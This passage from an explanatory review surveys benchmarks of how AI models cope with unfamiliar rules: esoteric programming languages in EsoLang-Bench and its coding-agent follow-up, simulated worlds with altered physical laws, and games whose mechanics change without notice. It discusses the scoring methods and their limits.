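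*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) extended the idea to 80 problems and five languages. Sharma and Chopra released the benchmark in March 2026 and revised it in May. The problems come in four tiers of 20, from printing "Hello World" and adding two numbers to classical algorithms such as finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. All five languages are Turing-complete, so they can in principle express any computation that Python can. A problem counts as solved only if the program produces exactly the right output on six test inputs.

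For each language, the table gives the number of GitHub repositories (shared code projects) that carry its topic tag and the highest score by any of the five models under any prompting method.

| Language | How a program works | Tagged repositories | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary text commands | 684,596 | 100 |
| JavaScript | Ordinary text commands | 648,084 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that move along a row of memory cells and change them | 2,028 | 6.2 |
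| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, which the computer can follow in any of four directions | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | A play whose dialogue performs the calculations | 11 | 2.5 |

Simple steps can take a lot of work in these languages. In Brainfuck, `[->+<]` moves a number from one cell to the next by subtracting 1, stepping right, adding 1 and stepping back until the first cell is empty. The input "5 7" arrives as the character codes 53, 32 and 55, where 32 is the space. To add the two numbers, a program has to account for these codes and then turn the total back into codes for printable digits. In one of Sharma and Chopra's examples, a model's first attempt read two characters and added their codes, but the second character would have been the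 space.

### What the models could use

Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, each under five conditions. In the simplest, the prompt contained documentation for the language and a problem description. The second condition added three solved examples. In the third, the model received its program's results on the test inputs and could revise the program up to five times. In the fourth, a second model turned those results into written advice. In the fifth, separate steps handled planning, coding and criticism. The models had no web access, and each response could contain at most 32,000 tokens.

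GPT-5.4 achieved the highest score, 11.2%, by solving nine Befunge-98 problems when it could revise its programs. All nine were in the easiest tier, as was every other success in the study. Written advice from a second model did not improve the score further. Repeated attempts helped only a little, raising GPT-5.4's Befunge-98 score with documentation alone from 5.0% on one attempt to 8.8% when one success in eight attempts was enough. Repeated attempts had helped GPT-4 far more in ThonPy, which suggests that GPT-5.4 mostly lacked a workable method in Befunge-98.

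The three solved examples made almost no difference. Across all 25 pairings of model and language, the number of problems solved rose from 26 to 31 out of 2,000. This gain of 0.25 percentage points is less than the 0.8 points that Sharma and Chopra report.

The three examples listed for Whitespace (printing "Hello World", adding two integers and summing the numbers from 1 to N) have the same titles and numbers as problems in the test. Sharma and Chopra say that the examples gave away no solutions, so the list may contain a mistake. If it doesn't, each model had the answers to three test problems in its prompt and still scored zero in Whitespace. That would suggest that the models had trouble writing out the program, regardless of how well they understood the language.

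The token limit may also have mattered. Sharma and Chopra chose it to leave plenty of room for long programs, but a model's reasoning often counts toward the same limit. In a later study, one successful Brainfuck program for adding two integers was 24,500 characters long. Shorter solutions exist, but a model that could find only long ones would have had little room to write them.

### Two kinds of failure

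When GPT-5.4 worked from documentation alone, its errors differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid code, and many ran to the end but printed the wrong answer. It often seemed to recognise the right algorithm but made mistakes in the details, such as moving one memory cell too far. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of its programs broke the rules of the language and never ran. Its Whitespace programs often contained visible characters, including English introductions, even when the prompt forbade them.

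Sharma and Chopra suggest that this difference arose because the models had seen enough Brainfuck and Befunge-98 in training to learn the syntax, but not enough of the other three languages. Their repository counts don't fit this well, because Befunge-98 has fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace. The errors also changed between versions of the study. The original EsoLang-Bench website reported that 59.2% of the Shakespeare failures were programs that started and then crashed, and described the models as recognising the syntax. In the May version, most Shakespeare programs did not start.

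### Are the languages too rare or too hard?

Sharma and Chopra's central claim in *EsoLang-Bench* is that models fail because these languages are rare in their training data. The data are secret, so they estimate rarity from repository counts. By this measure, the five languages are about 340 to 62,000 times rarer than Python. An earlier abstract claimed that they had 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data, which nobody outside the companies that train the models could check.

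Repository counts are easier to check but are a rough guide. Tags are optional, and programmers may be less likely to use a long one such as "shakespeare-programming-language" than a short one such as "python". A project with the Brainfuck tag might contain only a Brainfuck interpreter written in another language. The counts also miss code on forums and wikis. Sharma and Chopra argue that tags undercount all languages alike, so the ratios are sound. That is an assumption, but the ratios would have to be very wrong for Shakespeare to be as common as Python.

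Repository counts are less useful for comparing the rare languages with one another. Brainfuck has more than 20 times as many repositories as Befunge-98, but its best score is lower. Shakespeare has the fewest repositories but a better score than Whitespace or Unlambda. If rarity were the main influence on performance within this group, the scores should follow the counts more closely.

The languages may instead be hard for reasons unrelated to training data. The inventors of Brainfuck and Unlambda deliberately left out features that make programming easier, and a person who had read all the documentation would still find them laborious. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are hard by design, but answer the objection in an appendix with four kinds of evidence. AI systems have solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They have also contributed to new results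 in mathematics and algorithm design. Language models remain accurate in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. Finally, when models analysed nested mathematical functions, their performance fell gradually as the nesting deepened, without the sudden drop to zero that EsoLang-Bench found.

Most of this evidence addresses whether the problems themselves are too hard. The near-perfect scores in Python and JavaScript already show that they are not, so success at olympiad mathematics adds little. The remaining question is whether Brainfuck is hard to write however much of it one has read. Rust is a better comparison, but its designers meant it for practical use, so it differs from Brainfuck in difficulty as well as rarity. Sharma and Chopra concede that their evidence is consistent with scarce training data as the cause but does not prove it. They suggest that a proper test would use an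 invented language of matched complexity and vary how much of it a model saw in training.

Languages close to Python separate rarity from difficulty a little better, because they can be unfamiliar without being laborious to use. GPT-4 wrote correct programs in one of them, ThonPy, far more often than any model did in the rare languages of EsoLang-Bench, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and models differed. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. According to Sharma and Chopra, all four derive from Python, and examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. They think the examples helped because the models could draw on what they knew of Python. The 2025 study also tested a more generous method, in which people checked the models' solutions and added the correct ones to later prompts.

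Examples can also help by providing a template. In the study by Han and colleagues, the larger of two Qwen2.5 Coder models printed two-letter words in Befunge correctly 8% of the time after one example and 94% after ten. It needed to change only the letters in the examples, and it never wrote a correct program for factorials or Fibonacci numbers. A rise in accuracy after a few examples is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a language, unless the new problems need programs with a different structure from the examples.

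### The same languages with tools

Sharma and Chopra had one piece of evidence that the documentation was sufficient. One of them had used it to solve most of the problems, testing each program in an interpreter, the software that runs it. The models couldn't experiment as freely, because even in the conditions with feedback they could revise a program only five times.

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models much more freedom in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They tested six coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, on the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in order and could keep its notes and code between problems. It could run its programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions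 to each problem. From the hidden tests, it saw only how many inputs a program had handled correctly.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the best scores from the earlier study for comparison.

| System | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model without tools | 0 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 agent | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 agent | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
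| GPT-5.4 mini agent | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |

Both studies tested GPT-5.4 with the same reasoning setting. It solved none of the Whitespace problems in the first study and all of them in the second. Whitespace was presumably just as rare in its training data both times, so rarity alone can't explain the zero in the first study. The six agents averaged 84% on Whitespace, the easiest language, and 35% on Brainfuck, the hardest, although Brainfuck has 16 times as many tagged repositories.

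The two studies also differed in other ways. Their instructions were different, and the languages may have differed slightly too. A sample Shakespeare program in the first study includes the line "You are 72", which the instructions in the second list as invalid. The original website had also reported a much smaller benefit from tools, with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reaching 13.8% in Brainfuck.

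### Writing a program to write the program

The two strongest agents often used metaprogramming, writing Python programs that generated Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing that code directly. Claude Opus 4.6 switched to this technique on the problem of adding two integers, after its handwritten 1,884-character Brainfuck program failed the hidden tests. Its Python generator produced the 24,500-character program mentioned earlier, which passed. The generator could name memory cells and reuse routines, so the agent no longer had to track every movement along the row of cells by hand.

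Sharma and colleagues then banned generators. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked almost as well as those in Python, so Python itself was not essential. To enforce the ban, the researchers took away the agents' general access to the command line, which may also have limited how the agents tested their programs and could explain some of the fall.

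Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with five when it could revise its work but had no tools. Part of the improvement between the studies must therefore come from other differences, such as unlimited testing or the chance to carry lessons forward. Sharma and colleagues report on their project page that the ban barely affected scores in Whitespace and Shakespeare. The earlier failures in these two languages probably came more from having to write a program in a chat reply, with little chance to test it, than from an inability to learn the rules.

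Keeping track of memory cells is an auxiliary demand, as counting may have been in the letter-string problems. A programmer who understands Brainfuck perfectly may still lose her place in a program thousands of symbols long. When a tool keeps track of the cells, the score should better measure whether the agent understands the rules and can find a solution.

As with the shuffled alphabet, though, the tool lets the agent return to something familiar, since an agent that writes a generator does most of its work in Python. But translating into Brainfuck is harder than looking up a letter's position. The agent has to build correct Brainfuck routines for tasks such as copying a number or printing it in decimal, and a mistake about how the language works will usually show up in the output. This is adaptive problem solving in one sense, since the solution must fit the rules in force. But it doesn't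 show that the agent thought of the strategy itself, because it may have learned the approach from published compilers that translate other languages into Brainfuck.

Another experiment suggests that knowing the strategy is not enough. Sharma and colleagues gave weaker agents a written description of it, and in a separate condition added a small library of working Python routines. Neither contained solutions to the test problems. The number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, changed as follows.

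| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently combine the routines into solutions, but could not write good enough routines themselves. The library already contained much of the knowledge of Brainfuck, so their higher scores are better evidence that they can use routines than that they understand the language. Claude Haiku 4.5 could do little even with the routines. Extra test runs similarly helped Claude Opus 4.6 but not Claude Haiku 4.5.

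The six agents differed much less on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test that asks models to fix faults in real Python projects. Their scores there lay within 6.6 points of one another, while their averages on the four rare languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the agents had far less to draw on in these languages than in Python, and that some could make up for it by experimenting. They do not claim that the languages were new to the agents, since the training data are closed. Because GPT-5.4 scored 99.7%, these 80 problems leave little room to measure improvement among the strongest agents with tools.

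## What happens when the laws of a simulated world are changed?

A simulator lets the tester change the world that an answer describes, for instance by making gravity weaken faster with distance, whereas ThonPy and Brainfuck change how the answer has to be written. Most simulator tests hide the new law, and the agent has to find it through experiments. With enough experiments, the strongest models can now predict events in many altered worlds, but they identify the law itself much less often.

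### Ways to alter a law

The smallest change is to a constant. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the voltage needed to stop them rises in a straight line with the light's frequency. One change in *SciGame* makes that line about 23% less steep.

Changing the exponent in a law alters how strongly one quantity responds to another. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite an example in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* from NewtonBench, a benchmark by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, where gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2.

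A tester can also add a term to a law. Under Hooke's law, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, and one variant in *SciGame* adds a term that grows with the cube of the force. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) goes further and changes the structure of the world in ways that no new number in the usual formula could describe. Some of its worlds contain invisible particles that pull on the visible ones, and in another the attraction periodically turns into repulsion.

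### An attraction that falls with the cube of distance

Suppose that two bodies attract each other with a force of 64 newtons at a distance of 1 metre, and that the force falls with the cube of the distance. A solver that assumes the usual inverse-square law needs only one measurement to set the constant in that law. If it measures the force at 1 metre, the law will give exactly 64 newtons there, and repeating the measurement won't reveal the mistake. Doubling one of the masses won't either, because the force doubles under both laws, so the solver has to change the distance.

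| Distance | True force (inverse cube) | Inverse square, fitted at 1 m | Inverse square with a fading factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 64 N | 64 N | 64 N |
| 2 m | 8 N | 16 N | 8 N |
| 4 m | 1 N | 4 N | 0.5 N |

At 2 metres, the inverse-square prediction is twice the true force. The solver can calculate the exponent by dividing the logarithm of the force ratio by the logarithm of the distance ratio, which here gives log 8 / log 2, or 3.

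If the measurements are noisy, the distances also have to be far apart. With a random error of 5% in each force, measurements at 1 and 1.1 metres give an exponent with a standard error of about 0.74, which is too large to reliably tell an exponent of 2 from one of 3. Measurements at 1 and 4 metres reduce the standard error to about 0.05.

Measurements at two distances still aren't enough to identify the kind of change the tester made. The law in the last column of the table keeps the inverse square but multiplies it by a factor that halves with every extra metre. It matches the inverse cube at 1 and 2 metres, so only the measurement at 4 metres distinguishes them. A solver that inferred an exponent of 3 from the first two points and stopped there would be right in the inverse-cube world but wrong in this one.

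### Two worlds behind one interface

*SciGame* uses this kind of comparison to test nine language models. It has 20 historical laws, such as Coulomb's law for electric charges, and 24 relations from research papers published in 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. Each law has an original world and an altered one, and the agent has the same inputs, ranges and measurements in both. The prompt includes a warning that the world may not follow familiar laws, but no description of how it differs.

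The altered versions of the recent laws often match the originals at both ends of a range and differ in between. One paper reports that davemaoite, a mineral deep in the Earth's mantle, changes its crystal structure at a temperature of 533 + 2.4*P* kelvins, where *P* is the pressure in gigapascals. The altered law gives the same temperatures at the lowest and highest pressures the agent can test, 36 and 124 GPa, so an agent that tested only those two would find nothing wrong with the published law. At 80 GPa, halfway between them, the original law gives 725 K and the altered one about 672 K.

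The agent finally submits a formula, and a program compares the formula's predictions with the simulator's outputs on hidden inputs. Under the lenient standard, every prediction must fall within a set tolerance. The strict standard also requires the formula to match the true one exactly. In the discovery version of each task, the agent must find the formula on its own. In the identification version, the prompt contains both the original and the altered formula, and the agent must work out which one applies.

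Agents attempt every task under three conditions. In the first, they receive no observations. In the second, they receive four observations that the designers chose. In the third, they choose their own experiments one at a time and stop when they are confident enough.

### What prior knowledge achieves alone

Without observations, an agent has only the description of the apparatus and its prior knowledge, so it cannot tell the original world from the altered one. *SciGame* confirmed that the correct formula for either world fails the prediction test in the other. Its success in the original world therefore shows how well the agent can do by relying on prior knowledge.

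Recall can take an agent quite far with the historical laws. Without any measurements, the nine models' average success under the lenient standard was 49% in the original worlds and zero in the altered ones. With four fixed observations, the averages rose to 84% and 14%. The gap between the original and altered worlds was then about 70 points, 49 of which were there before the agents saw any data.

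Prior knowledge includes more than remembered formulas. Without seeing any data, GPT-6 Astra met the lenient standard in 23.6% of its runs on the unaltered recent laws, though it never gave the exact formula. It may have derived a good approximation from general physics and the description of the apparatus.

The no-data condition also helps identify correct guesses that might otherwise look like adaptation. When the prompt contained both formulas for a historical law but no data, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 73.3% of original worlds and 31.7% of altered ones. These figures add up to roughly 100% because GPT-5.5 was answering the same question in both cases and sometimes guessed the altered formula.

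*SciGame* concludes that familiar priors hurt performance once the law has changed. The performance gap between the original and altered worlds can't establish this alone, because a correct prior also reduces the number of measurements an agent needs in the original. Coulomb's law has three inputs, the two charges and the distance. An agent that knows only that the force follows some power of each must find three exponents and a constant. Four well-chosen measurements are just enough for that and leave none to reveal a further effect. An agent without any expectations might therefore fail in both worlds, while one that expects Coulomb's law would succeed in the original, producing a gap even if its prior did no harm in the altered world.

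The identification tasks test harm better, since the agent only has to see which of two printed formulas fits the data. With four observations of a historical law, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra met the lenient standard every time in both the original and the altered worlds. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, fell from 95% in the original worlds to 45% in the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell from 96.7% to 58.3%. These two models seem to have favored the familiar law against the evidence, although the altered formulas may have been harder to evaluate.

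### Exact formulas and accurate predictions

The main results use the strict standard on the discovery tasks. With four fixed observations, *SciGame* reports average success rates of 58.6% on the original historical laws, 21.3% on the original recent laws and 8.9% on the altered recent laws. The individual scores in its results table average 52.4%, 17.0% and 8.6%, respectively. These discrepancies don't affect the most striking result, that no model exactly recovered any altered historical law from four observations.

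The following table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on the discovery tasks, in percent, with the lenient standard first and the strict standard second.

| Laws | No observations | Four fixed observations | Chosen experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, original | 56.7 / 36.7 | 100 / 66.7 | 100 / 63.3 |
| Historical, altered | 0 / 0 | 20.0 / 0 | 95.0 / 1.7 |
| Recent, original | 23.6 / 0 | 90.3 / 20.8 | 100 / 19.4 |
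| Recent, altered | 0 / 0 | 41.7 / 9.7 | 98.6 / 16.7 |

Astra's 16.7% in the last row was the best strict score of any model on altered recent laws. Its predictions in those same worlds were accurate in 98.6% of runs, so the low strict score alone doesn't show that it could hardly cope with the altered laws. Its strict score on the unaltered recent laws was only 19.4%, a difference of two runs with 72 runs in each group. Reliance on the published law therefore can't explain much of the failure, because Astra failed nearly as often when the published law was true.

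Part of the difficulty comes from the strict standard itself. In the identification tasks on unaltered recent laws, Astra's predictions were accurate in 97.2% of runs with chosen experiments, but its answers met the strict standard in only 48.6% of these runs, even though the correct formula was in the prompt. Some of the recent laws are also awkward to write down. One requires solving a fourth-degree equation, and another has nine exponential terms. The simulator also rounds many of its measurements, so the data may not determine an unfamiliar constant exactly.

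When the agent could see the formulas for the historical laws, altering them did not make the strict standard harder to meet. With four observations, Astra met it in 88.3% of altered worlds and 81.7% of original ones. The drop from 63.3% to 1.7% in the discovery tasks must therefore come mainly from having to find the formula.

The altered formulas may simply be more complicated than the originals. For the pendulum, *SciGame* lists three changes: the period now depends on the weight of the bob, another exponent becomes 1.2, and a new term links length and weight. It doesn't state whether one altered world contains all three changes. If it does, the agent has to replace a formula that has one important input with one that has two interacting inputs. Strong models tended to fit such relations with polynomials, which can predict accurately within the tested range without having the form of the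 true law.

Astra's high lenient scores also depended on the number of experiments. Choosing its own experiments helped because Astra could run more of them. After eight observations in altered recent worlds, it had succeeded in 30.6% of runs when it chose the experiments and 65.3% when the designers chose them. Most successful runs in which Astra chose the experiments needed 9 to 64 steps, and some needed more than 256.

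Weaker models could do worse when they chose their own experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra's lenient score on altered recent laws fell from 30.6% with four fixed observations to 5.6% when it chose its own experiments. Its score on the original recent laws also fell, from 63.9% to 26.4%, so the problem was not specific to altered laws. An agent that becomes confident too early submits its formula before it has enough evidence.

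### Does familiarity with the original law matter?

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity more directly with SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. In one setting, agents use real data to try to improve on published formulas. The other setting, Parallel, is an altered-rule test in which the researchers add a scientifically plausible piece of structure to a published formula. For example, they extend a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake with a term for the energy that the waves lose along the way. They fit the new formula to real data, imitate the noise in those data, and let the agent query the resulting simulator in up to ten batches.

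They also asked the 14 models to write the published formula from a description of its input and output variables, with no data. A model counted as remembering the formula if it succeeded in at least three of five attempts. There were 11 formulas that every model remembered and 46 that no model remembered. This test is similar to the no-observation condition in *SciGame*, except that it sorts the laws by familiarity before the experiment begins.

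In the altered worlds, the models recovered at least the published part of the law in 92% of runs on the 11 formulas that every model remembered, compared with 61% on the 46 that no model remembered. They recovered the complete altered law in 12% to 13% of runs in every group. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models found the published law but none found what Huang and colleagues had added to it.

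Models found the complete altered law at about the same rate, 12% to 13%, whether or not the original was well known. This suggests that familiarity was not a serious burden, but two opposing effects may have cancelled out. Remembering the published part gives a model a head start, but the model could also stop once it has found a law it recognises. Among runs that recovered the published part, about 14% went on to find the complete law when the formula was universally remembered, compared with about 20% when no model remembered it. However, the universally remembered group contains only 11 problems, and their additions may have been harder to detect.

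The strongest model, GPT-6, recovered the complete altered law in 42% of all problems and 39% of those whose published formula no model remembered, so its success can't depend much on recalling the original formula. These rates are far above the strict scores in *SciGame*, largely because the two tests have different criteria for success. The judge in SciLaws-Bench checks whether the submission has all the terms of the hidden law, and agents can collect about as many data points as the original research provided for training.

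### NewtonBench and the meaning of "equivalent"

NewtonBench came before both of these tests, and the alterations in *SciGame* are modeled on it. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes it as 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, with altered laws that keep the units consistent on both sides of the equation. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) breaks down the 27 tasks in each area into three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity for the surrounding system. In the simplest system, the agent measures the hidden law alone, while in the others, known equations lie between the law and what the agent observes.

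Submitted formulas are marked on whether they have the right form. According to *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), a formula can pass after algebraic rewriting, renaming of variables or fitting of constants, so an agent isn't marked down for writing 0.0273 instead of 2.4/88. But if the tester changes only a constant, the test can't detect recall, because the textbook formula would still count as correct.

According to Wiemann and colleagues, NewtonBench reported that frontier models reached roughly 30% accuracy on complex tasks and that even a very small amount of noise halved performance. This sensitivity is a reason to be cautious about *SciGame*, whose simulators add no random noise.

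Wiemann and colleagues also object that NewtonBench only shifts a law's parameters and leaves its type unchanged. That fairly describes replacing *r*² with *r*<sup>1.5</sup> in the law of gravity, but *SciGame* cites NewtonBench as its model for structural changes, including nonlinear transformations and interactions between inputs. The two accounts therefore disagree on how far the alterations go. Both NewtonBench and *SciGame* give the agent the relevant variables, although identifying them is often the hardest part of real research.

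### Worlds with hidden parts

Wiemann and colleagues designed *DiscoverPhysics* around this difficulty. It contains 22 simulated worlds, 11 of which they keep private. The agent places test particles, chooses their starting speeds and charges, and sees their later positions with 5% noise. Since it observes paths instead of forces, its mistakes can be hard to notice. In the inverse-cube world, for example, the agent could match the period of one circular orbit with an inverse-square law by adjusting the law's strength. It would need an orbit of a different radius to detect the error, because doubling the radius multiplies the period by 4 under the inverse cube and by about 2.8 under the inverse square.

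At the end, the agent submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the particles' motion. To pass, the program's error must be below 10% of the variation in the particles' paths, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 from a judging model. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 11 models, passing 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50.0% when one success in five attempts was enough. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, and no openly available model exceeded 9.1% even with five attempts.

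The top two models failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, but its explanations hardly improved after four rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a law early and then refined the numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 started more slowly and kept improving up to 16 rounds. Both models still failed in the worlds with hidden structure, such as extra dimensions or three species of particle, mainly because they experimented too little. In one case, an agent took measurements at too few points in time to notice that the force was changing.

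These failures could come from relying on ordinary physics, but *DiscoverPhysics* doesn't pair each world with an ordinary counterpart of the same difficulty. Finding an invisible particle would be hard even for an agent with no expectations. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* includes one room with ordinary physics, which is a partial safeguard because an agent that always reports a strange law will fail there.

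The way an agent organises its work also affects the score. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) made GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 keep several explicit causal models of the world, predict the result of each experiment under every model, and revise the models that failed. The share of *DiscoverPhysics* worlds passed within five attempts rose from 27.3% to 63.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 9.1% to 54.5% for GPT-5.4. All of these scores are multiples of one eleventh, so Zhao and colleagues probably used only the 11 public worlds, and their results may not be directly comparable with the original ones. Neither GPT model received new training, so much of their earlier difficulty with unfamiliar physics came from failing to test and revise ideas systematically.

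### Where the results conflict

The tests give very different impressions of how well models cope with altered laws.

| Test | Altered worlds or tasks | What counts as success | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SciGame*, historical laws | 20 | Accurate predictions | 95.0% |
| *SciGame*, historical laws | 20 | Accurate predictions and the exact formula | 1.7% |
| SciLaws-Bench (Huang and colleagues) | 118 | All terms of the hidden law | 42% |
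| NewtonBench, complex tasks | Part of 324 | A formula of the right form | About 30% |
| *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and colleagues) | 22 | Accurate predictions and a correct explanation | 26.4% on one attempt |

The first two rows come from the same runs of the same model, so the choice of standard alone can turn near-total success into near-total failure. Accurate prediction on new inputs seems the more relevant standard for testing adaptation, since an agent still applying the old law would fail it. Recovering the exact formula matters more for the separate question of whether the agent understands the world well enough to predict beyond the range it tested.

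Whether agents benefit from choosing their own experiments may depend on the alternative. In *DiscoverPhysics*, the two leading models did better with their own experiments than with random ones. In *SciGame*, when Astra was limited to eight observations, it did better with the designers' choices than with its own. Both results can hold because random measurements are easier to beat than planned ones.

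The ranking of models also differs between benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 10 points below GPT-5.5 at recovering hidden structure in SciLaws-Bench, but slightly above it on altered recent laws in *SciGame*. Huang and colleagues ran the models at a medium reasoning setting in SciLaws-Bench, while *SciGame* used a high setting for its GPT models.

### Acting under changed physics

An agent can also adapt to a new law without stating it. A cyclist on a wet road brakes earlier and takes corners more slowly without needing to know a formula for friction. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of adaptation in a version of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs.

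The test combines eight kinds of change with five physical situations, such as rolling, falling and sliding, to make 40 types of altered task. Each has a matching normal task, and a program can generate endless variations by moving the objects. The agent plays a series of normal tasks and then a series of altered ones. Because every change is paired with every situation, the tester can see whether an agent that copes with a change when objects roll can also cope with it when they fall.

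Gamage and colleagues made sure that no solution could bypass the change. In their bowling example, the lane becomes slippery, and every ball has to travel along it. They also chose pairs of tasks in which the altered version needs a different solution from the normal one. Wu and colleagues applied the same principle in arithmetic when they kept only sums whose answers differ between bases. In *NovPhy*, requiring a different solution also lets an agent detect a change just by noticing that its usual shot no longer works, so the test measures adaptation better than detection.

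Human players did far better than the 11 artificial agents, which included hand-written strategies and learning systems. Some agents that played the normal tasks well did much worse after a change, and those that adapted usually took longer than people. Since people could learn the altered tasks, difficulty alone can't explain the agents' failures. The main results of *SciGame*, *DiscoverPhysics* and SciLaws-Bench include no human players, so it is harder to judge how much of a low score is due to weaknesses in the models and how much to an altered world that anyone would find difficult.

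## What happens when a game's mechanics change and the player is not told?

In their chess test, Wu and colleagues told the model in the prompt that the knights and bishops had swapped places. A player that isn't told about a change usually discovers it when a solution that has always worked begins to fail, and only then can it look for the new rule and replan. Testers track its performance over many attempts because an average over the whole run would combine the drop in performance with the recovery.

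*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case. An agent in a grid world has learned to fetch a yellow key, unlock a door and walk to the goal. Then the yellow key stops working and a blue one opens the door instead. The agent might keep trying the yellow key, or decide that the door is broken. It might also discover what the blue key does and still fetch the yellow one next time.

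The Grid Game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) hides some of its rules, changes conditions during play and lets the agent's internal state drift. This makes it harder to tell why a move has stopped working, because the cause may be a change in the agent rather than in the world.

### Measuring the fall and the recovery

In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose five measures for such tests. Performance before the change is the success rate once the agent has mastered the old rules. The immediate drop is that rate minus the success rate after the change but before the agent has learned anything new. The time to adapt is how much more experience the agent needs before its performance settles, and the final level is its success rate from then on. The fifth measure compares how long a solution takes before and after the change.

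The learning curve below is invented. It describes an agent that reached the goal in 96% of episodes until the keys changed.

| Episodes of learning since the change | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 12 | 20 | 45 | 74 | 88 | 90 | 90 |

The agent's performance immediately drops 84 points, from 96% to 12%, and eventually settles at 90%. The time to recover depends on what counts as recovery. The agent needs 400 episodes to regain nine-tenths of its original level and 500 to settle at its new one, but it never returns to 96%.

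Balloch and colleagues also subtract the score of an agent that moves at random. If a random agent reached the goal in 5% of episodes, the old solution would beat it by only 7 percentage points after the change.

Researchers can also compare the experienced agent with a new one trained only on the altered grid. If the new agent also needs 500 episodes to reach 90%, the experienced agent may have relearned the task from scratch. Rapid recovery suggests that the experienced agent kept what still applied and replaced only the faulty part. A small drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the agent may have adapted within a single episode, or the change may never have affected its route.

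### A different key for the same door

NovGrid comes with eleven ready-made changes. One moves the goal, while the others leave it in place and alter the way there.

| Change | Effect on the stored route |
|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | The agent arrives with a key that no longer works |
| An unlocked door is now locked | The agent arrives without a key |
| The door needs two keys | The agent arrives with one key too few |
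| Picking something up takes two commands | The agent walks on without the key |
| Each forward command moves the agent two squares | The agent overshoots its turns |
| The agent can handle only blue objects, not yellow ones | The agent can't pick up the yellow key |
| Carrying an object changes the agent's speed | The moves after it picks up the key no longer fit |
| Moves sometimes fail to happen as chosen | The agent strays from the route, perhaps into lava |
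| A locked door is now unlocked | The route works, but the trip for the key is unnecessary |
| Lava is harmless | The route works, but a path across the lava may be shorter |
| The agent can reach objects two squares away | The route works, but takes more steps than necessary |

Balloch and colleagues sort the changes by how they affect the length of the best available solution. Barriers increase it, shortcuts reduce it, and "delta" changes, such as the new key, leave it the same. Delta changes are the best test of whether an agent depends on a stored route, because the altered task should be about as hard as the original. Shortcuts test whether an agent looks for a better route without being prompted by failure, since the old route still reaches the goal.

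To demonstrate the measures, Balloch and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, a common method of learning from rewards, on a 6 × 6 grid with two keys. After 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes, they changed which key opened the door. The agent's reward fell to about 0.05, compared with zero for random play. It rose to 0.22 after one more episode of training and settled at 0.8 after about 300,000 steps, lower than before the change.

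This agent had no special way to detect a change and could only continue its ordinary training, so Balloch and colleagues treat its result as a baseline for later agents to beat. Although only one fact about the grid had changed, the agent took more than half as many steps to recover as it had taken to train originally.

### New to whom?

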